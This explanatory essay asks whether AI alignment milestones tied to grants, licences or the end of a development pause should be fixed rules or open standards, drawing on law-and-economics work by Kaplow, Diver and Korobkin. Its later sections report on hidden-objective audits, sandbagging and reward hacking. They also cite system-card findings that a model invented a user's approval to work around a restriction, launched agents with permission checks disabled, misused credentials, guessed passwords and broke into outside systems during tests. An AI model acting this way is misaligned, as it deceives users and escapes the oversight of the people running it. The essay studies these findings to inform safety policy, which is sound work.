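# Specifying alignment progress milestones as rules or as standards

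## What is an alignment milestone, and what makes it a rule or a standard?

An alignment milestone is a stated level of progress in aligning AI systems, or in showing that they are aligned, on which a payment, permission or duty depends. An AI system is aligned when it has the goals its developers and users intend and behaves as they intend, even when nobody is checking. Alignment methods remain imperfect, and some funders, regulators and developers want to make funding or permission to proceed conditional on better ones.

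Anyone who writes such a condition has to decide how much of its meaning to settle beforehand. The milestone is a rule if the drafter names a test and a pass mark before the work starts. It is a standard if the drafter states the aim in general terms and lets an adjudicator, the person or body that decides whether someone has met the milestone, work out afterwards what the aim required. Lawyers and economists were debating this choice long before anyone drafted a condition about AI.

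### What can depend on alignment progress

The most common consequence attached to a milestone is a grant payment. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, opened a £15 million fund for alignment research with other governments, companies and charities. Grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, grantees receive their money monthly in arrears if they submit reports against milestones, and AISI's team reviews a final report to assess whether they have achieved all the agreed outcomes. An alignment milestone marks progress in alignment itself, for example "Auditors can find the objective that we planted." These grants can also include milestones that only mark completed work, such as "Deliver the dataset by March," which a team could meet without learning anything about how to align a model.

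Permission to train or release a model can also depend on alignment. A regulator could withhold a licence until the developer reaches a stated level. A developer can impose a similar condition on itself in a frontier safety policy, its published account of the dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold.

The most consequential decision anyone has proposed tying to alignment progress is when to end a pause in AI development. A pause is an extreme form of pacing, the deliberate moderation of the speed at which more capable systems appear. Proposals differ in what would end the pause, and some of the conditions have little to do with alignment. The bill that Sanders and Casar brought to the US Congress in September 2026, summarized in their *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and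 has set clear rules and processes for reviewing models. Officials could satisfy that condition even if alignment research made no progress. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposes the bill as going too far, but offers an informal alignment milestone in granting that a temporary pause may be necessary until there are "much better ideas about regulation and alignment".

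A more formal one appears in a statement that the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, launched in October 2025. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories call for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the prohibition would last until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. The consensus condition is a very open standard, because it doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be, which scientists count, or who would announce that it had been reached.

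### Why capability is easier to write down

Many thresholds in AI policy concern capability. A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability that triggers duties, such as the ability to break into a well-defended computer network without human help. It does not measure whether the system is aligned. A model could cross that threshold and be trustworthy, or fall well short of it and still deceive its users whenever it could.

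The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as the tasks a system can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. It defines alignment as a propensity, the system's tendency to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. They require different evidence. If a model breaks into a test network once, under fair conditions, that shows it can do so. But no single episode of good behaviour shows that a model is aligned, because that claim also covers untested situations, including ones where the model has evidence that nobody is watching. The glossary also allows for the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so a drafter who wants a fixed test has to choose whose intentions count.

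This advantage of capability thresholds holds for showing that a capability is present. Showing that one is absent is harder, because a model may perform below its ability on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A drafter who needs proof that a model *cannot* do something therefore faces some of the difficulty that alignment always presents.

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. For alignment, its result is nearly always a proxy, a measurable substitute for what the drafter cares about. The share of test conversations in which a model lies to its user is useful to know, but the drafter cares about conversations outside the test. To address this gap, the drafter can ask for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer might combine several evaluations, describe its monitoring,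 and explain why the remaining gaps are tolerable. Someone must then decide whether the argument is good enough, so a milestone that requires an adequate safety case leans towards being a standard, even when every evaluation in it has a numerical score.

### Rules and standards

"Drive no faster than 55 miles an hour" is a rule. The lawmaker has decided in advance what speed is too dangerous, so a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, which leaves the court to decide what speed was reasonable at that place and time, given the weather, the traffic and the road.

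*Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) uses almost the same pair, with a limit of 65, and describes a rule as a set of triggering facts tied to a definite result, so that no other circumstance matters once those facts are established. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), which is mainly about when each form costs less, distinguishes the two only by whether the law is given its content before or after people act. So a rule is a requirement whose content the drafter fixes before anyone acts, so that applying it needs only a finding of fact. A standard is a requirement in general terms, whose content a decision-maker supplies after the act.

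Speed is an imperfect proxy for danger. A driver doing 60 on a dry, empty road at dawn breaks the limit but endangers nobody, so the rule is over-inclusive, meaning that it prohibits conduct it should allow. It is also under-inclusive, because it allows a driver to do 50 in thick fog, which may kill someone. A standard can avoid both mistakes if the court judges well, but drivers then can't be certain beforehand what is legal. Alignment milestones written as rules can go wrong in the same ways, by counting work that brought no real progress or by excluding work that did.

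Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, argues that a rule can be more complex than a standard, because how much detail a requirement contains is a separate question from when somebody supplies that detail. Tax codes are rules, and they draw far more distinctions than a jury would if asked what a taxpayer should fairly pay. A standard can be crude in practice, because adjudicators with limited time look at only a few salient facts. A rule with exceptions is still a rule. Korobkin's example is a law giving custody of children to the mother on divorce unless she is addicted to drugs. The exception makes the law more complex, but a competent lawyer can still say in advance how it will apply, apart from some doubt about what "addicted" means in borderline cases. An alignment milestone with forty pages of test protocol could likewise be a rule, even though a standard might take only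 a single line.

Most real texts fall between a pure rule and a pure standard, and their position shifts over time. Korobkin describes a speed limit that starts as a pure rule and moves toward a standard as courts excuse drivers for unpredictable reasons. If courts excuse enough drivers, the limit becomes a standard in practice, though it is still worded as a rule. Precedent can move a standard toward a rule. Suppose that landlords must provide "habitable" apartments, and a court holds that an apartment without heating is not habitable. If later courts treat that decision as binding, the standard now contains a rule requiring heating. Drafters can also start in the middle by listing the factors an adjudicator must consider without fixing their weights.

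Wording is therefore an unreliable guide to whether something is a rule or a standard. Kaplow's example is a law against releasing "hazardous substances", which sounds like a standard. If everyone knows that the adjudicator will follow a recent government study of which substances are dangerous, the law works almost exactly like a rule that lists them. A milestone that called for "adequate" progress in alignment would also work like a rule if researchers knew that the panel judging it always went by the score on one published benchmark.

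"Standard" has another common meaning, which causes confusion in AI policy. A technical standard is a specification published by a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It may contain rules, standards in the legal sense, or both. In a technical standard, "keep all test records for five years" would be a rule, and "use appropriate test methods" would be a standard in the legal sense. Writers on AI also use "safety standards" loosely for any obligations on a developer, many of which are rules.

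The analogy with speed limits is imperfect because a court applying a speed limit penalises past driving, whereas the adjudicator of a milestone usually decides what may happen next, such as whether funding is released or training continues. Kaplow notes that his analysis needs modifying for decisions about future behaviour, such as granting a licence. Precision matters more in these decisions because a mistake directly permits the wrong activity or blocks the right one.

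### One milestone in both forms

Suppose that a drafter wants to mark progress in detecting hidden objectives, meaning goals that a model pursues but does not reveal. As a rule, the milestone might read: *auditors who do not know which of 20 models were trained to have a hidden objective classify at least 18 correctly.* As a standard, it might read: *auditors can reliably detect hidden objectives in current frontier models, in the judgement of an expert panel.* (Frontier models are the most capable of their time.)

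To apply the rule, someone compares the auditors' answers with the key and counts the correct ones. Auditors who guessed by tossing a coin would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts, but the pass mark separates good teams from fairly good ones much less sharply. If the verdicts are independent, a team that is right 80% of the time on any given model would still pass about one attempt in five, and a team that is right 90% of the time would fail about one in three. When choosing the pass mark, the drafter has to decide whether 80% accuracy should count as success. Under the standard, the panel decides this when it interprets "reliably". The panel must also decide which models are "current" on the day it sits, and whether skill at finding planted objectives carries over to objectives that arise unintentionally in training.

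The closest published experiment suggests how much detail the rule's short wording leaves out. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best of the extra tools, in which a second AI model writes many openings for the tested model to continue as plain text.

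These figures do not convert into a score out of 20. The agent had to name the behaviour, which is harder than sorting models into two groups. But every model had a behaviour to find, so the experiment could not show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. The main targets were built on Llama 3.3 70B, which is far from the frontier in late 2026. A similar success on such models might meet the rule as worded but fail to persuade an expert panel.

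For a drafter, the most important finding is that the results depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. When they trained models on documents describing it, the best tool raised the agent's success rate above 80%. When they used example conversations instead, the tool helped much less, and hardly at all after the models went through the stronger of two kinds of training against confession. "At least 18 of 20" could therefore be easy or nearly impossible to meet, depending on who prepares the 20 models and how. To be a rule in substance, the milestone would also have to specify that preparation.

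Three criteria help in choosing between the versions: gaming, resources and adaptability. Gaming means meeting the wording of a milestone, or persuading its judge, without making the progress the drafter intended. For example, if 18 of the 20 models had hidden objectives, a team that knew the proportion could pass by labelling every model suspect. Resources are the money, time and scarce expertise needed to write the milestone and decide whether someone has met it. Adaptability is how well the milestone still serves its purpose when models or research methods change after drafting.

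How much each criterion matters depends partly on who writes the milestone. A funder pays for research and can agree on terms with each grantee. A regulator binds companies that may object, and must be able to defend a refusal. A developer, such as Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy, sets conditions on its own conduct and may also decide whether it has met them.

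## When does law and economics favour a rule, and when a standard?

Law and economics favours whichever form, rule or standard, has the lower total cost. The costs of a milestone come from writing it, from the effort that people working towards it spend finding out what it requires, from deciding whether they have met it, and from wrong decisions. Ehrlich and Posner made an early comparison of this kind in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974). Diver based his list of costs in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) loosely on theirs, and Kaplow credits both works with several of the points in his 1992 article.

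### What the wording has to achieve

Diver's main example is a US aviation regulation that barred people aged 60 or over from piloting commercial airliners. He supposes that the regulator wants pilots to retire when the expected cost of accidents they cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. The regulator could set an age limit of 60. It could instead bar any pilot who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it could publish tables that combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measures, and disqualify pilots with particular combinations.

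Diver judges such wordings by their transparency, accessibility and congruence. Wording is transparent if its terms have clear meanings that everyone concerned shares. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real case without much effort, and congruent if it produces the results the policymaker wanted. The age limit is very transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. "Unreasonable risk" looks congruent, but people will interpret it differently. The tables may be objective and accurate, but they are hard to use.

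Amending the wording to fix one flaw tends to create another. If the regulator exempts healthy pilots over 60, it has to define "healthy". "Reasonably healthy" is vague. A requirement to lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but a poor guide to who can fly safely. A full set of medical tables would again be laborious. Listing relevant factors under "unreasonable risk" helps little unless the regulator also explains what each one means and how much it counts.

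The milestone on hidden objectives has the same difficulty. "At least 18 of 20" is more transparent than "reliably detect", but "reliably detect" looks more congruent, meaning closer to what the drafter wants. Diver warns against judging congruence by appearance, because people can misinterpret vague wording and apply it to the wrong cases. In his terms, greater transparency may replace errors of misapplication, which the adjudicator makes, with errors of misspecification, which the drafter makes and which affect every case.

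### Who bears the cost, and when

Kaplow compares rules and standards by the costs of drafting a requirement, advising the people subject to it, and adjudicating. A rule costs more to draft because the research has to come first. For example, an agency must study which substances are hazardous, and in what amounts, before it can list the ones nobody may release into the water supply. A standard that merely forbids releasing "hazardous substances" postpones this work. Each firm must then predict what a court would consider hazardous, and each court must investigate. Korobkin describes the public costs as front-loaded for rules and back-loaded for standards.

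Drafting costs include the effort of reaching agreement. Diver, citing Ehrlich and Posner, expects legislatures and multi-member commissions to prefer open wording, because members find it harder to agree on a precise line as their number grows and their values diverge. A committee of alignment researchers who disagree about what alignment is would face the same difficulty.

Drafting a rule is a one-time expense, but the rule saves on advice and adjudication each time someone uses it, so the case for a rule depends heavily on how often that happens. Kaplow would specify in advance how to dispose of dry-cleaning and automotive fluids, because many small businesses handle them and few could work out the effects. For rarely used substances, he thinks the research may not be worthwhile, as most of the situations it would cover may never arise. Frequency here means how often people act under the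 requirement, which can far exceed the number of disputes, since a rule may guide thousands of firms that never go before an adjudicator.

Kaplow also expects people to comply better with rules, because they can learn more easily what a rule requires. Fewer people then give up harmless activities for fear of a penalty, and fewer go ahead with harmful ones because they wrongly think they won't be punished. Rules can improve compliance in this way even if a court applying a standard would draw finer distinctions, since those distinctions affect behaviour only when people can foresee them. *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* makes a related point about legal advice.

 

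According to that 1997 article, a legislature might expect people to pay for legal advice before they act under a rule but not under a standard. Looking up a rule takes little work, while predicting how a court would apply a standard requires studying case law.

Uncertainty about what the law requires can also lead people to take excessive care. Kaplow's example is negligence law, where slightly more care can free someone from a large liability, so people who don't know exactly how much is required may take more than they need to. Very great uncertainty can have the opposite effect. A laboratory facing a vaguely worded milestone could likewise spend far more than the drafter intended, or decide that the target is too unpredictable to pursue.

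A standard is sometimes easier to follow than a rule. Korobkin imagines a manufacturer who wants to put a by-product in a landfill near houses. If the law allows "reasonable" disposal, the manufacturer may need to study the health risks, the neighbourhood and the alternatives. But if "reasonable" means whatever others in the trade do, the manufacturer probably knows the answer already, and a complicated rule would take longer to learn. A standard for alignment research could also be easy to follow if the field had settled customs about what counts as good evidence.

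The usual complaint that rules are over-inclusive applies mainly to simple rules, because a drafter can make a rule as detailed as they like. For example, a drafter who worries about fog can set a lower speed limit for it in advance.

More detailed rules take more work to draft, learn and apply, but not everyone has to learn them. Kaplow describes complex rules about which roads vehicles carrying hazardous materials may use. Most drivers can ignore these rules, while those who regularly carry such materials have good reason to study them. A long alignment protocol could work similarly if only a few well-funded developers had to follow it.

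### The break-even number

Simple algebra can express this comparison. Let D be the cost of drafting a requirement. Let a be the cost of applying it to one decision, including what the applicant spends on interpreting it, and let e be the expected loss from error in that decision. The expected loss is the probability of a wrong decision multiplied by the cost of one. Over n decisions, the total cost of either form is:

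D + n(a + e)

Setting the total for the rule equal to the total for the standard and solving for n gives the break-even number:

n* = (D_rule − D_std) / [(a_std + e_std) − (a_rule + e_rule)]

The numerator is the extra cost of drafting the rule, and the denominator is what the rule saves on each decision. If the denominator is zero or negative, no number of decisions can offset the extra drafting cost.

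The figures below are invented and are in millions of pounds. In this example, a wrong decision costs £10 million, and the rule produces one 9% of the time and the standard 4%.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, paid once | 6 | 1 |
| Applying it, per decision | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Expected loss from error, per decision | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Total after 4 decisions | 10.4 | 7.4 |
| Total after 10 decisions | 17 | 17 |
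| Total after 30 decisions | 39 | 49 |

The rule costs 5 more to draft than the standard and saves 0.5 per decision, so it breaks even after 10 decisions, or 20 months at six decisions a year. If research makes the test obsolete before then, the standard would have been the better choice.

The break-even point is very sensitive to the rule's error rate. If the rule went wrong 12% of the time instead of 9%, it would need 25 decisions to break even, which would take just over four years. At 14%, it would never break even.

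The formula counts only decisions, but some teams plan around a milestone without ever coming up for a decision. Suppose there are four such teams for each decision, and each would spend 0.1 more on interpreting the standard than on interpreting the rule. The rule then saves 0.9 per decision and breaks even between the fifth and sixth decisions. The formula also assumes that every decision under the standard requires the same amount of resources. If an adjudicator publishes reasons, later decisions can require less, and the rule would then need more decisions to break even.

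### When only the developer knows what compliance costs

Kaplow's analysis assumes that the cost of complying is public information. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) examines the case where each firm knows its own cost and the regulator does not. In the paper's example, a regulator must set one minimum level of capital, high or low, for every bank. High capital makes the financial system safer, but the benefit is worth the expense only at banks with low compliance costs.

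Under a rule, the regulator sets the banks' minimum capital using its best guess about them. Under a standard, it tells the banks to take due care, watches how much capital they choose, and only then sets the minimum. Their choices can reveal their costs, but some banks will guess the minimum wrong and have to pay to adjust.

With many small banks, this information can be valuable. In one of the paper's numerical examples, high capital brings a public benefit of 0.5 per bank and costs a low-cost bank 0.1 and a high-cost bank 1. Adjusting later costs 0.05, and the regulator considers every possible share of low-cost banks equally likely. High capital therefore costs the average bank 0.55, which exceeds the benefit, so the best rule requires only low capital and yields a net benefit of zero. The standard yields 0.076 per bank on average, even though some banks always adjust, either because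 they must or because they choose to. But if adjustment costs more than 0.1, all the banks make the same initial choice, and the regulator learns nothing from it.

A single large bank can influence the outcome by moving first. In another of the paper's illustrations, the public benefit is 0.75 and the two possible compliance costs are still 0.1 and 1. If late adjustment costs 0.7, making even a low-cost bank change would cost 0.8 in total, more than the benefit. The bank can therefore choose low capital, knowing that the regulator will not find it worthwhile to object. If the bank is 90% likely to have low costs, a rule requiring high capital from the start would have given an expected net benefit of 0.56, compared with zero under the standard.

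A standard can do better than a rule even for a large firm if adjustment costs are moderate, between 0.1 and 0.25 in this example. The bank starts with high capital, the regulator sets a low minimum, and only a high-cost bank pays to reduce its capital.

A large AI developer could be in a similar position to the single bank. Suppose it finishes an expensive training run and then asks a panel whether the model is aligned well enough to release. If fixing a poorly aligned model would mean repeating much of the training, the panel may hesitate to demand it. A test fixed before training would avoid that problem if the regulator enforced it. Kotowski and colleagues assume that it would, on the grounds that a regulator may face consequences for failing to enforce a rule it has announced. They also assume that the regulator knows how much the public gains from compliance, which they admit may be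 a formidable requirement even for bank capital. That gain would be even harder to estimate for alignment.

### Few decisions and fast-changing knowledge

The basic cost comparison seems to favour standards for alignment. Few companies develop frontier models, so a milestone for releasing them would apply to few decisions. If five developers each needed one decision a year, the hypothetical rule above would take two years to recover its drafting cost. The knowledge behind the test could change considerably in that time. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to justify one year and cheap enough the next. A standard requiring "cost-justified" precautions would cover both years, while a rule about the device would need rewriting.

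Research grants are more numerous, but that doesn't necessarily justify the cost of drafting a precise test. At its usual grant sizes, AISI's £15 million alignment fund could support 15 to 300 projects. But if each project has its own milestones, an adjudicator may apply each set only once, and spending millions on a precise test for a single £200,000 grant would make no sense. The drafting cost would be spread across many grants only if they shared the same test.

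Diver gives another reason why permission to release a model might depend on a standard. He observes that policymakers tend to write less transparent requirements for licences than for prohibitions, and argues that this is often sensible. A prohibition tells the public what not to do, whereas a licensing requirement mainly helps officials predict what an applicant will do. Licensing decisions also tend to concern large and complicated matters, such as a new competitor entering a market, for which simple tests are prone to error. Some require officials to choose the best of several applicants, as the judges of a research prize must. Diver makes an exception for decisions that are numerous but individually minor, such as those about driving licences, where the savings from transparency outweigh its drawbacks.

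An alignment milestone is only partly like a licence, because its drafter usually hopes to influence what researchers do before the decision. Kaplow notes that when a decision concerns future conduct, it may not matter whether the requirement is settled early or late, since people get a definite answer before they act either way. But he adds that his usual analysis still applies to the extent that the decision affects earlier incentives. A funder that pays for progress in detecting hidden objectives wants teams to choose their methods with that goal in mind, and teams make those choices long before any panel meets.

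Kaplow is generally sceptical about waiting for decided cases to supply a standard's meaning. Many precedents rest on little more information than the drafter had at the start, and people have no guidance until the cases are decided. He suggests that commissioning a study at the outset may be more efficient. Kaplow's objection is weaker when research is moving quickly, because waiting a year may produce knowledge that no earlier study could have. It is stronger when the open question is a choice, such as whether 80% accuracy is good enough, because the drafter can make that choice as well now as later.

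### Reasons to fix the test anyway

Higher stakes favour whichever form leads to fewer mistakes. A wrong decision about an advanced AI system could be extremely costly, but that alone does not favour a rule or a standard. In the invented example, the rule saves 1.0 per decision in application costs but loses 0.5 through extra errors. If a wrong decision cost 20 instead of 10, the extra errors would also cost 1.0 per decision, leaving no saving to offset the cost of drafting the rule, however many decisions it covered.

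However, high stakes can justify spending more on the rule. Suppose it cost 12 to draft a test detailed enough to match the standard's 4% error rate, and 0.3 per decision to apply it. The test would become cheaper than the standard at the thirteenth decision, however much a mistake cost, because the error rates would be equal. Diver expects policymakers to choose flexible or intricate wording where misclassification is very costly, and a detailed rule is one kind of intricate wording. It is unclear, though, whether anyone could write such a test for alignment.

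People also need notice of what they must achieve. A research team planning two years of work, or a developer committing money to a training run, has to choose a target before the adjudicator decides. Courts have sometimes insisted on clarity even in licensing. Diver cites an Oregon case in which a judge barred a liquor board from refusing further applications until it wrote rules explaining its vague "public interest" test. But he also cites a case in which a federal court told the broadcasting regulator to consider requests for waivers from rules it had applied too rigidly. The need for notice is therefore a reason to fix more of the test in advance, though perhaps not all of it.

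Drafters may undervalue notice because other people bear the burden when it is missing. Kaplow mentions that regulators may care more about their own costs than about those of the people they regulate. A funder can save money by writing "substantial progress" and leaving 50 applicants to work out what it means. The total cost may be higher, but little of it comes out of the funder's budget.

The remaining reason for a rule is distrust of the adjudicator. The panel may lack expertise, or the developer may have captured it, and a developer that judges its own milestones has an interest in passing them. If such an adjudicator erred 14% of the time instead of 4%, the original rule would be cheaper by the fourth decision. If each mistake also cost £1 billion instead of £10 million, the rule would be cheaper from the first decision. With the 4% adjudicator and mistakes costing £1 billion each,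 the standard would be cheaper from the first decision onward.

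## Which parts of alignment can be tested by a measure fixed in advance?

Whether a rule is preferable to a standard depends heavily on how often the rule gives the wrong answer. For an alignment milestone, that error rate depends on whether the drafter can find something measurable that tracks alignment. Several measures exist, and a few are good enough to support a rule about a narrow question, but none shows that a model is aligned.

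### What it would mean to solve alignment

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith sets four conditions for solving the problem. People must avoid a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power in ways neither their users nor designers intended and become the dominant actors on the planet. People must gain access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. They must also have built superintelligent agents, and be able to use those agents' main beneficial capabilities safely. Carlsmith leaves out stricter demands, such as methods that would work for the most powerful AI anyone could ever build, or a guarantee that control will last forever.

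Even this fairly modest definition would make a bad milestone for ending a pause. One of its conditions is that superintelligent agents exist, so nobody could meet it without first doing what the pause forbids. An adjudicator would also have to decide which benefits are the "main" ones. Carlsmith's earlier *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* required only that people could elicit "some significant portion" of those benefits from the superintelligent agents, a standard that is no easier to apply.

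Carlsmith also considers an earlier point that might suit a drafter better. At that point, people would have safe access to AI that falls short of superintelligence but can help them manage the transition, for instance by designing the next generation of systems safely. Someone would still need evidence that the AI was not undermining this work.

### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

A record of good behaviour reassures some researchers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. He finds current models more aligned than he expected. But Jan Leike of Anthropic told the same outlet that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because models were not yet really superhuman. Models have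 kept improving since. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing. Good behaviour by weaker models is limited evidence about systems whose work people struggle to check.

Rare misconduct is also hard to find by sampling. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no misconduct, the true rate p could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as the solution of

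(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is close to 3/n. So 4,100 clean trials would rule out rates above about 1 in 1,400. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

Some of the conduct that worries developers is very rare. Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model worked around a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of responses, in one case by inventing a quotation in which the user approved a deletion. It tried to launch other agents with their permission checks switched off in fewer than 0.001%. A test of 4,100 ordinary sessions would have a 96% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 sessions. Testers can improve those odds by choosing scenarios likely to elicit the behaviour, but then they need some idea of what to look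 for. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of tests to characterise.

A low rate of misbehavior also doesn't measure how much damage each lapse can do. *Section 4a*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, notes that Anthropic called this model its best-aligned so far "by a significant margin" but also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves, even if it misbehaves less often.

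### Rates of bad behaviour in tests

Anthropic's automated behavioural audit tests each model's conduct in about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. An AI investigator writes the model's instructions, plays the user, and sometimes gives the model real tools on an isolated computer. A second AI scores the transcripts on several dozen traits, such as deceiving the user or bypassing a required human approval. The scores are a proxy for how the model would behave in real use.

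Mythos 5.1 did better on overall misaligned behaviour than Claude Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had described at its release as its most aligned model to date on this audit. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios. A rule demanding "less than 2 out of 10" would mean little, but a rule could require a new model to do no worse than an older one. Mythos 5.1 would pass such a rule if the older model were Mythos 5 but fail if it were Opus 5.

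The drafter would also have to keep the audit unchanged. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes an earlier version with 2,300 sessions and about 1,150 scenarios. To compare a score from that version with a current one, someone would need to run the older model again.

Rates for a single kind of misconduct also depend on the test. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring instead of doing the task properly. In a large family of coding tasks during training, Mythos 5.1 cheated and earned a reward for it in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. On a related set of tasks, the rate was roughly 20% when unsuccessful attempts were also counted. In new tests of computer use, the model's rate of reward hacking was around 15%. When a task opened on a login screen and Anthropic supplied no password, the model tried to guess one every time, as did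 all the company's other production models. A rule such as "cheats in fewer than 1% of tasks" would therefore settle very little unless it also specified the tasks and defined cheating.

A test fixed in advance can also miss misbehavior that appears only in newer environments. Anthropic flagged Mythos 5.1 for misusing credentials in 0.43% of episodes across the full mix of environments, which included newer ones. It flagged no episodes in the environments that the earliest models in the comparison had also trained on, so a rule that used only those older environments would have given the model a perfect score.

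Events in 2026 showed that good test results can miss serious problems. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to an existing model, Claude Opus 4.8, in tests of behaviour. That summer, the company disclosed that Claude models, including Mythos 5, had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. External evaluators caught these incidents, which Anthropic's internal alignment evaluations had missed. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and says that finding the most concerning behaviours before release "remains challenging". It lists very long tasks and groups of AI agents working together among the known gaps in its audit. Another problem is that models can recognise a test and behave better during it.

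### Scores that rise with capability

A safety score can also improve for reasons that have little to do with alignment. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything apart from general ability. They condensed each model's results on standard capability tests into one number, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that number across many models. Several correlated closely, including a widely used test of truthfulness, but others, such as tests of social bias, did not.

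A team could meet a milestone based on a benchmark of the first kind just by training a larger model. If the milestone was meant to slow development until alignment caught up, it would instead reward teams for training larger models.

A benchmark that correlates with capability may still have value, since more capable models may really be better in the respect it measures, and a benchmark that shows no correlation may be measuring noise instead of alignment. But a drafter who wants to pay for better alignment methods has to separate their effect from the effect of scale. One way is to train copies of a single base model with different methods and compare the results.

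UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, part of the research agenda for its Alignment Project, calls for benchmarks made up of problems that realistically stand in for future alignment problems, and on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or do worse. It also calls for a test of how well reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, judge the quality of research advice. Whoever builds that test would have to show that its scores don't simply follow general progress in AI. UK AISI says it knew of no earlier work on either question.

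There has been more progress on honesty. Ren and others built a benchmark called MASK, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says it believes without that pressure. A model can therefore score well even if it knows little. Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.1 show why it matters to separate honesty from knowledge. On a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the model scored about the same as Mythos 5 and higher than every other earlier Claude model. But on MASK it was less honest than other recent Claude models. For example, it was more willing to assert that the moon landing was faked when its instructions called for this and it judged the lie fairly harmless. A rule could use a MASK score if its drafter only wanted to measure lying under pressure.

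### Audits of models with planted objectives

When researchers plant a hidden objective in a model, they know the right answer and can check an auditor's findings against it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, and to keep quiet about this. Three of four teams discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model from outside, did not. AuditBench later applied the same idea to many more models. However, the drafter usually cares about whether auditors could find an objective that nobody had planted.

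Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposes organising the field around such experiments. Researchers who design model architectures can measure their progress by how well a model predicts text. Marks suggests that alignment auditors should similarly build tools that raise the success rate of AI auditing agents on a standard set of test models. Using agents makes the measure repeatable, because an agent can start afresh each time, while a human team that has finished an audit knows the answer and can't take the same test again. This would also make a rule based on the measure easy to apply many times.

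Marks adds that much of this did not exist yet. There was only one good test model for open-ended audits, and building it had taken 8 to 12 person-months, though Marks guessed that another would take 1.5 to 3.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in the comments that the biggest scientific advances introduce new concepts, and nobody can score them on measures built from the old ones. It would have been about as hard to predict which open problems in biology Darwin's theory would solve as to invent the theory. Ngo wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does. He thinks bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people.

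Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but replied that he was proposing one particular metric after thinking for a long time about what auditing is, and that Ngo had not shown what was wrong with it. He also pointed out that Ngo's argument counts against setting any concrete problem in advance, even one without a numerical measure. He thought researchers can show that an insight is real by solving a problem nobody else can solve, but conceded that a change in the field's concepts could change which problems matter.

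*Making progress bars for Alignment*, which announced a hackathon for building alignment tests, argues that flawed targets have been better than none for general AI and that alignment needs some too. But the hackathon's organisers also wanted some participants to build models that scored highly on a safety benchmark without having the intended values.

Ngo's objection seems most serious when much of the field's money depends on a single score, because researchers then have little freedom to look for better concepts. A single grant for improving audits would do far less damage if its metric turned out to be wrong. The objection also matters less for a test used only to decide whether a developer may release a model, since such a test need not guide research. But a dangerous model could still pass a release test built on mistaken concepts.

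Two other commenters were more worried about the test models than about the use of a score. Fabien Roger expects a given auditing method to succeed almost always or almost never on a given model. If he is right, a team that could recognise four of five kinds of hidden objective might pass the "18 of 20" rule every time when the test models had objectives of those four kinds, and nearly always fail when they had the fifth. Adding more models of the same kind to the test would not fix this problem.

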